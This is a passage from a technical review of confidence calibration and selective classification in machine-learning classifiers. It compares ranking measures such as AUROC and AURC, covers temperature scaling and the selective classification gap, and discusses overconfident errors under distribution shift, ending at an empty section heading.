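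Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that Jev's scores can't be calibrated in general. Two companies may define spam the same way but receive different mail. Jev gives both the same probability for the same message, so its scores may be calibrated for one company and miscalibrated for the other. The argument is sound unless Jev's probabilities are correct for each individual message, and simple tests suggest that they aren't. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, relays a test with 400 rolls of a fair die. Jev always chose face 1, with an average probability of 83%, and was right 19% of the time. Different populations can't explain that error, because the odds of a fair die are the same for everyone.

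Predicting a die roll is an unusual task for a classifier, so tests on ordinary tasks are more informative. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), which presents a rival open model with an ECE of 0.062, tested Jev on six public datasets. The table compares Jev's result with others.

| Test | Material | ECE of Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Brom and Weigang | 1,000 voice-assistant requests in English | 0.019 |
| *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* | 22 datasets, answers pooled | 0.028 |
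| *General Decision Models* | 36 datasets | 0.053 |
| *Releasing the Inner Jev* | average over 6 datasets | 0.066 |
| *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* | average over 33 datasets | 0.074 |
| Islam | 1,232 bank support messages | 0.086 |

The figures 0.028 and 0.074 come from the same paper but cover different sets of datasets. Pooling tends to give lower values, because gaps in opposite directions cancel and large datasets dominate. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 pooled datasets. Rafe and Das found a different error when they used Jev to code police reports of Texas crashes. Jev overstated how common the coded events were, and its probabilities were not extreme enough, with a calibration slope of 1.63.

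The differences extend to the top of the scale. Brom and Weigang found that 724 of the 728 (99.5%) Portuguese answers with a probability of 1.00 were right. Jev rounds to two decimals, so 1.00 can mean anything from 0.995 upwards, and the result is compatible with calibration. In Islam's test on bank messages, answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time. The error rate was more than four times as high, and a user can't filter out these errors by raising the threshold because 1.0 is already the maximum.

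Jev also returns a confidence value, which is not a probability of being right. Brom and Weigang give its formula as (kp − 1)/(k − 1), where p is the top probability and k is the number of options. A probability of 0.8 becomes a confidence of 0.75 with five options and 0.6 with two. A user who compared this value with a threshold computed from costs would reject too many answers even if the underlying probabilities were perfect.

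Users can recalibrate Jev with their own labelled examples, as Molas recommends. Islam fitted a temperature to 50 bank messages, and the median ECE on the remaining messages fell from 0.092 to 0.059. Fitting it to 400 messages lowered the ECE only to 0.058, so a single temperature could not remove the remaining error. Rafe and Das used labels from human readers to reduce the calibration error on crash reports by a factor of 3.3. Rounding limits these corrections. About three quarters of the answers in Brom and Weigang's test had a probability of exactly 1.00, and no rescaling can separate them. Because Jev reports probabilities to two decimals, users also cannot apply a threshold of 0.999, which they would need when errors are very serious.

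A correction made for one population also has to be checked on any new one. Brom and Weigang chose a threshold on English requests to keep accuracy among accepted answers at 95% or more. When they applied it to the same kinds of requests in 51 other combinations of language and region, it reliably met the target in 8.

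## Whether wrong predictions score lower than right ones

The first premise of the argument for rejection is that wrong predictions mostly score lower than right ones. This depends on how the confidence score ranks predictions, which calibration doesn't determine. Suppose a classifier with 90% accuracy scores every right prediction 0.60 and every wrong one 0.55. With the two scores in separate bins, its ECE is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.415, which is very poor, yet a threshold of 0.58 rejects all the errors and nothing else. A model with the same accuracy that always outputs 0.9 has an ECE of 0, but no threshold separates its right predictions from its wrong ones. Two models can also have the same accuracy and ECE but rank their predictions differently, as *Expert load matters* (2023) illustrates with five predictions from each.

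Failure prediction, also called misclassification detection, is the task of using confidence scores to separate wrong predictions from right ones. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) measures success by the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. This probability equals the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of right predictions scoring above a threshold against the share of wrong ones, as the threshold varies. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

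Galil and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.88, with a median of 0.85, across 523 ImageNet classifiers, using maximum softmax probability as the confidence score. For a typical classifier, if one wrong and one right prediction are picked at random, the wrong one has the higher score about 15% of the time. People who rate their confidence in their own answers in psychology experiments usually reach 0.6 to 0.75, though on different tasks. Wrong predictions therefore score lower on average, but exceptions are common, and where they fall in the ranking matters a great deal.

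### Measures of ranking and how they disagree

A risk-coverage curve shows the effect of the ranking at every cutoff. In the worked case of 1,000 predictions, selective risk rises from 0.5% for the top 600 to 10% for the whole list. No ranking could keep the curve at zero throughout, since a system that accepts everything accepts all the errors. The best a classifier with accuracy a can do is to place every right prediction above every error. Its selective risk at coverage c is then

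0 if c ≤ a, and 1 − a/c if c > a.

With 90% accuracy, for example, even a perfect ranking has a selective risk of 1 − 0.90/0.95 = 5.3% at 95% coverage.

Four measures condense the ranking into one number:

- AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average selective risk over all coverages.
- Excess AURC subtracts the area under the best possible curve, (1 − a) + a ln a.
- AUROC is the pairwise probability described above.
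- AUGRC, which Traub and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the area under a curve that plots the residual error rate, rather than selective risk, against coverage.

The table gives all four for the worked case, assuming that predictions within each score bin are in random order. In the last column, the 50 predictions in the lowest bin that were right are now wrong too, and every score is unchanged.

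| | Worked case | Perfect ranking | Random ranking | 50 more low-scoring errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.0157 | 0.0052 | 0.1000 | 0.0188 |
| Excess AURC (lower is better) | 0.0105 | 0 | 0.0948 | 0.0069 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.920 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.969 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.0122 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.0152 |

The extra errors make AURC and AUGRC worse but improve AUROC and excess AURC. A system with a threshold of 0.85 accepts the same 880 predictions, with the same 30 errors, in both cases. Ding and colleagues used a similar construction to argue that AUROC rewards inaccurate classifiers. Galil and colleagues reply that the altered classifier does separate its errors better, and that in practice AUROC is almost unrelated to accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.03 across their 523 models. They are right about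 ranking, but their reply also means that AUROC alone is a poor basis for choosing between classifiers.

Excess AURC does not fully remove the influence of accuracy either. If the scores are random, it equals −a ln a, where a is the accuracy. This gives 0.32 for a classifier with 20% accuracy and 0.18 for one with 80%, although neither classifier's scores separate right predictions from wrong ones and both have an AUROC of 0.5. AURC depends on accuracy even more strongly. Galil and colleagues imagine two stock-market models. The first is right 95% of the time and always outputs 0.95. The second is right 40% of the time and outputs 0.6 when right and 0.4 when wrong. An investor could use the second without losing money by rejecting every prediction scored 0.4. Its AURC is still far worse, at 0.23 by the formula above (the paper gives 0.12), compared with 0.05 for the first.

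Even for a single classifier, where accuracy is fixed, the measures can disagree about which score is better. Suppose an error sits at position u in the sorted list, so that a share u of the inputs score at least as high. The system accepts this error at every coverage from u to 1. It therefore adds an amount proportional to −ln u to AURC, but only 1 − u to AUGRC. An error in the middle of the list adds 0.69 to one and 0.50 to the other. An error 1% from the top adds 4.6 and 0.99. AURC thus gives much more weight to errors with very high scores. AUGRC does not, and for a fixed classifier it always orders two scores as AUROC does, because

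AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2.

Two confidence scores can rank the same 90 right predictions and 10 errors differently. Suppose the first ranks one error at the top and the other nine at the bottom, while the second places all ten errors at ranks 81 to 90. The first has the higher AUROC, 0.900 against 0.889, because only one error ranks above any right prediction. But a system with a 1% limit on selective risk can't use the first score at any coverage, since the error at the top is still 1.1% of the first 91 predictions. With the second score, the system can accept 80 predictions without any error. The second score also has the better (lower) AURC, 0.017 against 0.057.

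The same conflict occurs in real systems. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, compared two scores for rejecting wrongly labelled regions of street scenes. The score with the higher AUROC (0.8420 against 0.8375) also had a slightly higher failure rate among the regions it kept at 90% coverage (24.7% against 24.5%). Part of the reason may be that the AUROC pools all regions, while the failure rate gives each image equal weight.

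A designer who already has an error limit can compare the coverage each classifier reaches within that limit instead of using these averages. This can change which classifier they choose. In a study by Galil and colleagues, EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and a better AURC than a small vision transformer, ViT-B/32-SAM, but could not reach 95% selective accuracy at any coverage. The small transformer stayed above 95% at every coverage below half, and the best transformer in the study reached 99% at a coverage of 47%.

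### The dispute over whether calibration helps

A score can be well calibrated and still rank predictions badly, so the effect of calibration methods on rejection has to be tested, and researchers have reached conflicting conclusions. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) conclude that many popular methods make errors harder to detect. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times each, with and without training methods meant to improve calibration. They also tested methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind absent from the training data. The table gives AUROC, in percent, for one of the networks, ResNet110.

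| Method | Purpose | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | baseline | 90.1 | 84.9 |
| Focal loss | calibration | 90.7 | 84.6 |
| Mixup | calibration | 86.2 | 84.6 |
| Label smoothing | calibration | 81.4 | 82.4 |
| Outlier exposure | out-of-distribution detection | 90.0 | 83.8 |
| Largest logit as the score | out-of-distribution detection | 85.0 | 77.7 |
| Energy score | out-of-distribution detection | 84.7 | 76.8 |

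The harm to ranking varies widely. Label smoothing lowered ranking performance by 9 to 10 points on CIFAR-10 with all three networks, and by 0.7 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-100. Focal loss did little harm on CIFAR-100, although it cut ResNet110's ECE from 15.0% to 5.7%. Better calibration therefore doesn't have to make ranking worse, and calibration methods differ too much to be judged as a group.

On CIFAR-100, mixup raised ResNet110's accuracy from 73.3% to 75.4% and slightly improved AURC, but worsened both AUROC and excess AURC. AURC improved because there were fewer errors to reject. On CIFAR-10, at a threshold that accepts 95% of right predictions, mixup accepted 41% of errors, compared with 43% for the baseline. The large drop in AUROC must therefore come partly from stricter thresholds, where some errors now score higher than many right predictions. AURC weights such errors heavily, and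 it worsened from 0.0095 to 0.0163 even though accuracy improved slightly. A safety engineer would probably choose a strict threshold, where mixup does worse than the baseline.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm from calibration training to lower confidence on all inputs, including those the network classifies correctly. This explanation is incomplete, because lowering every score by the same amount would not change their order. Some correct predictions must lose more confidence than some errors. Zhu and colleagues find signs of this with label smoothing, where predictions with the same score differ more in their true chance of being right, which increases grouping loss.

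Their account of the out-of-distribution methods is more persuasive. Errors on familiar classes tend to occur when an input lies between two classes, where even the most probable class has a modest probability. Unfamiliar inputs can lie anywhere far from the training data, including places where softmax gives one class nearly all the probability. A good detector of unfamiliar inputs therefore has to estimate how typical an input is, whereas Chow's rule uses the probability of the most probable class. For example, a score based on the largest logit ranks a prediction with logits (10, 9.5, 0) above one with logits (5, 0, 0), even though the top class has a softmax probability of only 0.62 in the first and 0.99 in the second. Large logits may indicate that an input is familiar, but their size doesn't help to decide between two close classes.

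Galil and colleagues fitted a temperature for each of their 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that temperature scaling improved both AUROC and performance with rejection for most of them. Zhu and colleagues, however, found that fitting the temperature on validation data lowered AUROC in all six combinations of network and dataset, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Even fitting it on the test data raised AUROC by at most 0.24 points.

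The two results may reflect the same pattern. Galil and colleagues also report that overconfident classifiers, those with a fitted temperature above 1, tended to get worse at ranking, while those with a temperature below 1 tended to improve. Le-Coz and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*, found that ImageNet networks are mostly underconfident, so most of the 523 would have had temperatures below 1. The CIFAR networks were probably overconfident, since training methods that lower confidence improved their calibration. None of the three papers tests this explanation directly, and the number of classes also differs, from 10 or 100 in one study to 1,000 in the other.

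Le-Coz and colleagues also found that the best method for calibration was not the one to use for ranking. They treat calibration as a yes-or-no problem, whether the prediction is correct, and calibrate only the top score. With this change, histogram binning lowered the average ECE of the ResNet networks on ImageNet from 15.3% to 0.55%, compared with 1.9% for temperature scaling. They still recommend temperature scaling or isotonic regression when an application needs to rank predictions, because binning gives groups of predictions the same score. In the worked example, binning gives the top 600 predictions a score of 0.995. If the three errors among them all rank below the top 400, the original scores let a system accept those 400 predictions with no errors. After binning, the system can only accept all 600, none, or a random selection.

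Vector scaling fails for another reason. It corrects each class separately, and on ImageNet 25,000 labelled images supply only 25 examples per class, so the corrections partly fit chance patterns. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) cites the same experiments as evidence that histogram binning, vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling all lower AUROC, and advises against using these methods for rejection.

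### The selective classification gap

Rabanser and Papernot try to settle the dispute with a general argument. A correction that preserves the order of the scores, such as Platt scaling with a positive slope, can't change which predictions a system accepts at a given coverage.

The selective classification gap measures how much a better ordering of predictions could improve selective accuracy. At coverage c, it is the best possible selective accuracy minus the system's actual selective accuracy. Summed over all coverages, the gap equals excess AURC.

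The gap splits exactly into two parts. Let η(x) be the true chance that the classifier's prediction on input x is right. Let A be the share c of inputs that the system accepts, and let A\* be an equally large set containing the inputs with the highest η. The selective accuracy on each set is the average of η over it. Adding and subtracting the average over A\* gives

gap(c) = [best possible accuracy − average η over A\*] + [average η over A\* − average η over A].

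Neither part can be negative. The first arises because the best possible curve assumes advance knowledge of which predictions are right, whereas even an ideal score gives only the probability that each one is right. The second is the ranking error, the accuracy that the system loses by accepting the wrong inputs.

In the previous section's example, all 690 images are scored 0.8, but the classifier's chance of being right is 0.99 on the 500 daylight images and 0.3 on the 190 night images. If the system accepts 500 images, a perfect ranking would give an accuracy of 1, since 552 predictions are right. The best achievable ranking accepts the daylight images and gives an accuracy of 0.99. Because the actual scores are all equal, the system picks at random and its expected accuracy is 0.80. That is 0.20 below perfect, of which 0.01 is unavoidable for this classifier and 0.19 is ranking error.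 Calibration can't reduce the ranking error, because the scores are already calibrated and any function of 0.8 gives all 690 images the same new score. A score that also used the brightness of the image could remove it.

Rabanser and Papernot also offer a finer breakdown. They bound the measured gap by the sum of five terms:

- the error rate that even an ideal classifier would have on the accepted inputs;
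- the classifier's distance from that ideal;
- the ranking error;
- a sampling term that shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples;
- a remainder for imperfect training and for differences between training and test data.

This bound is less secure than the two-part identity. With two classes, the distance from the ideal is defined as the average difference between η(x) and the probability of class 1. Suppose class 1 has a probability of 0.3 for every input, and a poor classifier always predicts class 1. At 30% coverage the best possible accuracy is 1 and the actual accuracy is 0.3, a gap of 0.7. The ideal classifier's error rate is 0.3, and the distance and the ranking error are both 0 by definition, so with unlimited test data the terms add up to less than the gap. Defining the distance as the accuracy lost relative to the ideal classifier fixes the bound, but the first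 two terms then add up to the whole selective risk, which the gap can never exceed anyway. The five terms are a useful list of causes, though the sum doesn't show how much each contributes.

The experiments support the main point about ranking. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) reports results for three networks on CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs. Besides temperature scaling, the table includes two methods that can change the ranking: self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training, and an ensemble that averages five networks. Each cell gives the total gap followed by the ECE.

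| Method | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

On the small network, temperature scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error but barely changed excess AURC. Self-adaptive training reduced excess AURC more but left most of the calibration error. The ensemble had the lowest excess AURC each time, though this may be partly because higher accuracy lowers the measure by itself.

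The same caution applies to a comparison of the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 language models. Rabanser and Papernot report that the larger model has a smaller gap (0.082 against 0.107) on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and conclude that greater capacity reduces the gap. But the larger model was also right more often (74.5% against 59.6%). At those accuracies, random scores would give gaps of 0.219 for the larger model and 0.308 for the smaller, so the measured gaps are 37% and 35% of the random ones. By that standard, the larger model ranks its answers no better than the smaller one.

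### When temperature scaling changes the order

Temperature scaling is an odd case, because it preserves the order of the classes for each input but not always the order of the inputs. Let dⱼ be the distance of logit j below the top logit. The top score at temperature T is

1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/T)),

with the sum taken over the other classes. With two classes there is only one distance. A larger distance gives a higher score at every temperature, so the order never changes.

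With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence. For example, one input might have logits (20, 18, 0) and another (3, 0, 0). The largest logit exceeds the other two by 2 and 20 for the first input, and by 3 in both cases for the second.

| Logits | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (20, 18, 0) | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 0.909 | 0.691 |

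A threshold of 0.9 on the original scores accepts only the second input, while a threshold of 0.7 after scaling accepts only the first. The two scores cross at T = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44, where both are 0.80. The order reverses because raising the temperature increases the weight of every rival class, and the second input has two rivals while the first has one.

The temperature changes what the score measures. At very low temperatures the score ranks inputs by the gap between the top two logits, and at very high temperatures by how far the top logit lies above the average of all logits. The improvements that Galil and colleagues saw at temperatures below 1 would fit the idea that the runner-up class is more informative about the chance of error than the other classes are.

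Two inputs swap order when the fitted temperature lies beyond the one at which their scores are equal. In the example, every temperature above 1.44 reverses the order. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare because the scores are equal only at isolated temperatures, but isolated crossings don't make swaps rare. An experiment on CIFAR-100 gives better evidence that swaps have little effect there, since temperature scaling changed the gap by at most 0.001. Evidently few pairs swap, or the helpful and harmful swaps roughly cancel.

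### Predicting the classifier's own errors

The true chances η(x) are unknown, so the ranking error can't be computed directly. Researchers can instead train a second model, called a loss predictor, to estimate whether the classifier's prediction for each input is wrong. If the loss predictor does this better than the classifier's own confidence score, that score leaves out some available information about errors.

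Gollakota and colleagues (2025), whose theorem Rabanser and Papernot adapt, connect this test to multicalibration, the requirement that scores match frequencies within every group on a list. They define a loss predictor's advantage as the reduction in mean squared error compared with the classifier's own estimate. For the 690 sign images, the classifier always estimates a 0.2 chance of error, which gives a mean squared error of 0.16. A loss predictor that can tell day from night outputs 0.01 or 0.7 and has a mean squared error of 0.065. Its advantage is 0.095, equal to the grouping loss calculated earlier.

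With no restriction on the loss predictor or the groups, the largest possible advantage is the average squared difference between the score and the true chance of being right. The largest multicalibration error, with weights between −1 and 1 on the inputs, is the average absolute difference, here 0.275, so if either quantity is zero, both are. The theorem extends this link to limited sets of predictors. The multicalibration error over a matching list of groups is at least half the largest advantage, and at most the square root of the largest advantage over a slightly wider set of predictors. A loss predictor that beats the confidence score therefore also identifies a group of inputs on which the score is miscalibrated.

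Rabanser and Papernot go further and claim that the ranking error at any coverage is at most the square root of twice the largest advantage. Their proof drops a division by the coverage, and the claim can fail badly at low coverage. Suppose 1% of inputs score 0.99 and are always wrong, while the other 99% score 0.9 and are right 90% of the time. The largest possible advantage is 0.01 × 0.99² ≈ 0.0098, so the ranking error should be at most 0.14. But a system that accepts only the top 1% is always wrong, and it could have been right 90% of the time by accepting other inputs instead, so its ranking error is 0.9. Even when a loss predictor has almost no advantage on average, the few predictions with the highest scores may therefore be unreliable.

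Loss prediction is still an informative test of how well a confidence score ranks all inputs. Rabanser and Papernot trained small loss predictors on the internal features of ResNet-18 classifiers and tracked their advantage over the softmax score as the classifiers trained. On CIFAR-10 the advantage stayed near zero, so the softmax score already contained most of the information the predictor could find. On two harder tasks, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of car models, the advantage grew considerably, with or without temperature scaling. The network's features there held information about its errors that the softmax score had lost.

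## Why thresholds miss overconfident errors

A loss predictor that beats the softmax score shows that the score misranks some errors, but whether the classifier can meet a strict error limit depends on where those errors fall in the ranking. The designer can reject errors in the middle by raising the threshold, but overconfident errors score so high that any usable threshold accepts them. Even if wrong predictions mostly score lower than right ones, as premise 1 requires, enough errors can remain at the top to exceed the limit.

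### Two meanings of overconfidence

A classifier is usually called overconfident when its mean score exceeds its accuracy. If 1,000 predictions score 0.99 and 900 of them are right, the gap is 9 points, and lowering the scores to 0.90 removes it. In the 2022 workshop paper *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, Scholz, Hauer and colleagues also apply the term to individual wrong predictions with high scores, even when the scores match the true error rate. They consider these the worst failures a network can produce, because the rest of the system relies on the high score and takes no precautions.

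Overconfidence on average and overconfidence in individual errors can each occur without the other. A classifier that scores 10,000 predictions at 0.999 and gets 10 of them wrong is perfectly calibrated, yet no threshold up to 0.999 rejects any of the 10 errors. A classifier can also be underconfident on average, with 95% accuracy and scores between 0.5 and 0.7, and still give some of its errors the highest scores. Any threshold that accepts a useful number of predictions also accepts those errors. An individual error is overconfident because of how its score ranks among the others, so a correction that preserves the ranking can't fix it.

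Scholz and colleagues tested softmax thresholds on two small networks. On German traffic signs, a threshold of 0.8 rejected 15% of the images and 76% of the errors, which cut the residual error rate from 9.5% to 2.3%. On pictures of clothing, a threshold of 0.9 rejected 29% of the images and 84% of the errors, which cut the residual error rate from 12.0% to 1.9%. The remaining 2.3% on the traffic signs amounts to about 290 of the 12,630 test images, which the threshold missed because their scores were all at least 0.8.

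### The limit set by the highest-scoring errors

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 inputs and makes 500 errors, 50 of which score above 0.999.

| | Score above 0.999 | Lower score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 6,000 | 3,500 | 9,500 |
| Wrong | 50 | 450 | 500 |

Any threshold up to 0.999 accepts the 50 errors. At 0.999 the system rejects 90% of all errors, but coverage has fallen to 60.5% and selective risk is still 50/6,050 = 0.83%. If the limit is 0.1%, that risk is about eight times too high.

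Raising the threshold further lowers selective risk only if errors in the top group tend to score lower than correct predictions. If the scores order the group randomly, selective risk stays at about 0.83% however few predictions the system accepts. Accepting a fifth of the group would leave about 1,200 correct predictions and 10 errors. The residual error rate would be 0.1%, but only because the system withholds 88% of its predictions. To keep all 6,000 correct predictions and hold selective risk to 0.1%, the system could accept at most 6 errors. A better score would therefore have to rank 44 of the 50 errors below every correct prediction in the group.

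The usual averages, such as AUROC, can hide this problem. If the other 450 errors ranked below every correct prediction, the AUROC would be 0.93, but the top group would impose the same limit. Recalibration reveals the problem. If the mean score in the top group is 0.9995, the scores imply 3 errors, when there are actually 50. Recalibration replaces those scores with the group's measured accuracy, 0.992, so a threshold of 0.999 rejects every prediction. The designer learns that the target is out of reach but still can't tell which 50 predictions are wrong.

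### How training produces confident errors

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the logits grow, even after a network classifies every training example correctly. With two classes, the loss on a correct prediction is log(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the true class's logit minus the other. The loss is 0.127 when d is 2, 0.018 when d is 4 and 0.0003 when d is 8. It never reaches zero, so once all the training predictions are right, multiplying every logit by a constant above 1 always lowers the training loss. This scaling also raises the scores of wrong predictions. If the wrong class's logit leads by 2 on a test input, the prediction has a score of 0.88. If further training multiplies the logits by 4, the lead becomes 8 and the score 0.9997.

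If all logits grew by a factor of 4, a temperature of 4 would undo the change exactly, so such growth mainly produces overconfidence on average. It can also damage the ranking of predictions by confidence through rounding. In the common 32-bit number format, a two-class score rounds to exactly 1 once the larger logit leads by more than about 17, so right and wrong predictions beyond that point are tied even though their logits differ. Real training also doesn't scale all logits equally. Zhu and colleagues observed with several models and datasets that a network can get worse at separating its errors from its correct predictions as training continues.

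Another weakness of softmax is that it compares only the classes on the network's list. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, give the example of a classifier trained on cows and camels that receives a photograph of a screwdriver. Suppose a clear photograph of a cow produces logits of 9 for cow and 3 for camel, while the screwdriver produces −8 and −14. The screwdriver matches both classes very poorly, but softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 6 in both cases, so both images score 0.998 for cow. Calibration on more cows and camels can't correct this, because among those images a score of 0.998 may well be right 99.8% of the time. The scores estimate the chance of each class assuming the image shows one of them, and there is no score for "none of these".

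In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) measured how high such scores are in practice. They trained an image network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, such as cats and trucks, then gave it other images. The last column uses the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 test images.

| Images | Mean top score | Share accepted |
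|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 95% |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 78% |
| Objects from the CIFAR-100 classes | 0.764 | 72% |
| Smoothed random noise | 0.825 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10 test images altered on purpose | 1.000 | 100% |

Unfamiliar images score lower on average, so the score helps somewhat to identify them. The threshold is also lenient, and a stricter one would reject more of them, along with more familiar images. But even a small share of unfamiliar inputs can produce enough errors to reach a strict error limit. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are house numbers, this system accepts about 78 of them, all of which are errors, and 9,405 of the other inputs. The house numbers alone then add 0.8 percentage points to the selective risk. Scores designed to detect out-of-distribution inputs can help, but they worsen ranking, as described earlier.

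### Far from the training data

Hein and colleagues also proved that a large class of networks becomes more confident as inputs move away from the training data. The theorem covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. These networks can also include the usual convolution and pooling layers.

1. Each ReLU is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the whole network is a linear function of the input, z = Vx + a. The network has finitely many units, so there are finitely many on-off patterns, and each pattern applies in one convex region of the input space.
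2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves outwards along a straight line. The line can't re-enter a convex region that it has left, and there are finitely many regions, so beyond some point it stays in one region for good.
3. In that region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of V. Unless two rows are identical, one class has the largest product vₖ · x for almost every direction x.
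4. The lead of that class over every other class therefore grows in proportion to α, and its softmax score approaches 1.

For example, with two classes and a lead of 0.3α + 0.2, the score is 0.62 at α = 1, 0.96 at α = 10 and 0.9999 at α = 30. A temperature of 2 halves the lead, so the input must be about twice as far away to reach the same score. A reject option based on the score doesn't help either, because distant inputs score highest.

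This isn't true of every classifier. Hein and colleagues show that in a radial basis function network, where each training point influences only the region around it, all logits shrink towards zero far from the data. The scores then approach 1/K for K classes, so a threshold would reject these inputs.

The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range. To test whether it matters for images, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three others. They then moved the pixels back into the valid range, and at least 98.7% of the resulting images still had confidence above 95%. This shows that confident errors are possible on valid images, but not that they are common, because cameras rarely produce such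 high-contrast noise. The theorem also doesn't cover transformers, which aren't piecewise linear because they rescale their features to a fixed size, though they may still be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

### Wrong labels and misleading features

Wrong labels in the training data can teach a network to make confident mistakes, depending on the pattern of the errors. If annotators label a random 30% of faded stop signs as yield, the output with the lowest expected loss is 0.7 for stop. A rejecting system needs this low score to recognise that the prediction is uncertain. But if a mistake in the instructions leads annotators to label 98% of faded stop signs as yield, the best output is 0.98 for yield. Most of these predictions would match the labels in test data from the same annotators, so neither calibration nor a threshold measured on that data would reveal the problem. Random label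 mistakes do similar harm when a network is large enough to memorise them, because it may then give similar inputs the same wrong class with a high score.

Some images are ambiguous even to careful annotators. Rabanser and Papernot used human-relabelled versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to find the images that annotators disagreed on most. A trained classifier had lower selective accuracy on the more disputed images. No confidence score can remove errors caused by real ambiguity, but a good score would rank those images low.

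A classifier can also learn misleading features from correct labels, because any feature that separates the classes in the training data can reduce its loss, whether or not it is the reason for the labels. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, found signs of this in guard models, which are language models that classify messages as safe or unsafe. They fed prompts to several guards from left to right, a tenth at a time. The score for "unsafe" often jumped from low to nearly 1 when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, even if the rest of the prompt made it harmless. WildGuard, one of the most accurate guards in their tests, also flagged 23% of harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding wording, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

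### Confidence under distribution shift

Fog, blur or a new camera can change an image so that the network's logits favour the wrong class by a wide margin. Training penalises such a margin only on images like those in the training set. Accuracy therefore falls under distribution shift, but the confidence scores may not fall with it.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of confidence methods under shift. They altered the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. In a dataset of online advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the categories describing each advertisement with random ones. They fitted temperature scaling on unaltered data, as an engineer would before deployment. The table gives the median ECE across the altered datasets, then the upper quartile,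 which a quarter of them exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

Temperature scaling still improved calibration on the images, though less as the alterations became stronger, and it made calibration worse on the advertisements. Ensembles did best on images. All methods became less accurate and less well calibrated as the shift grew.

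Another experiment by Ovadia and colleagues gives a better indication of how many errors remain among the most confident predictions, which ECE doesn't measure. They trained networks to assign DNA sequences to 10 groups of bacteria, then tested them on a mixture of those groups and 60 unfamiliar ones. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or higher were correct. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore leave a selective risk above 35%. The exact figure depends on the proportion of unfamiliar sequences in the mixture, since every prediction on them is an error.

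Rabanser and Papernot tested selective accuracy under shift more directly in 2025. They used CIFAR-10-C, a collection of altered CIFAR-10 images, and Camelyon17, a cancer detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. The selective classification gap widened on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10-C it grew with the severity of the alterations. They conclude that rejection no longer picks out the easy inputs. Their curves don't fully establish this, because the gap also tends to grow when accuracy falls, even if the score ranks predictions equally well. But accepted predictions do become less accurate at the same coverage, which is what matters for the surrounding system.

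Recalibrating on the new inputs does not solve the problem. Shao, Yang and Ren (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Network Classifiers on Out-of-Distribution Datasets*, fitted temperature scaling and a binning method to labelled examples from the shifted data, but many misclassified images still had high scores afterwards. New labels can correct the average confidence, but the errors stay mixed in with the right predictions unless the correction uses more information than the top score.

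### Inputs altered on purpose

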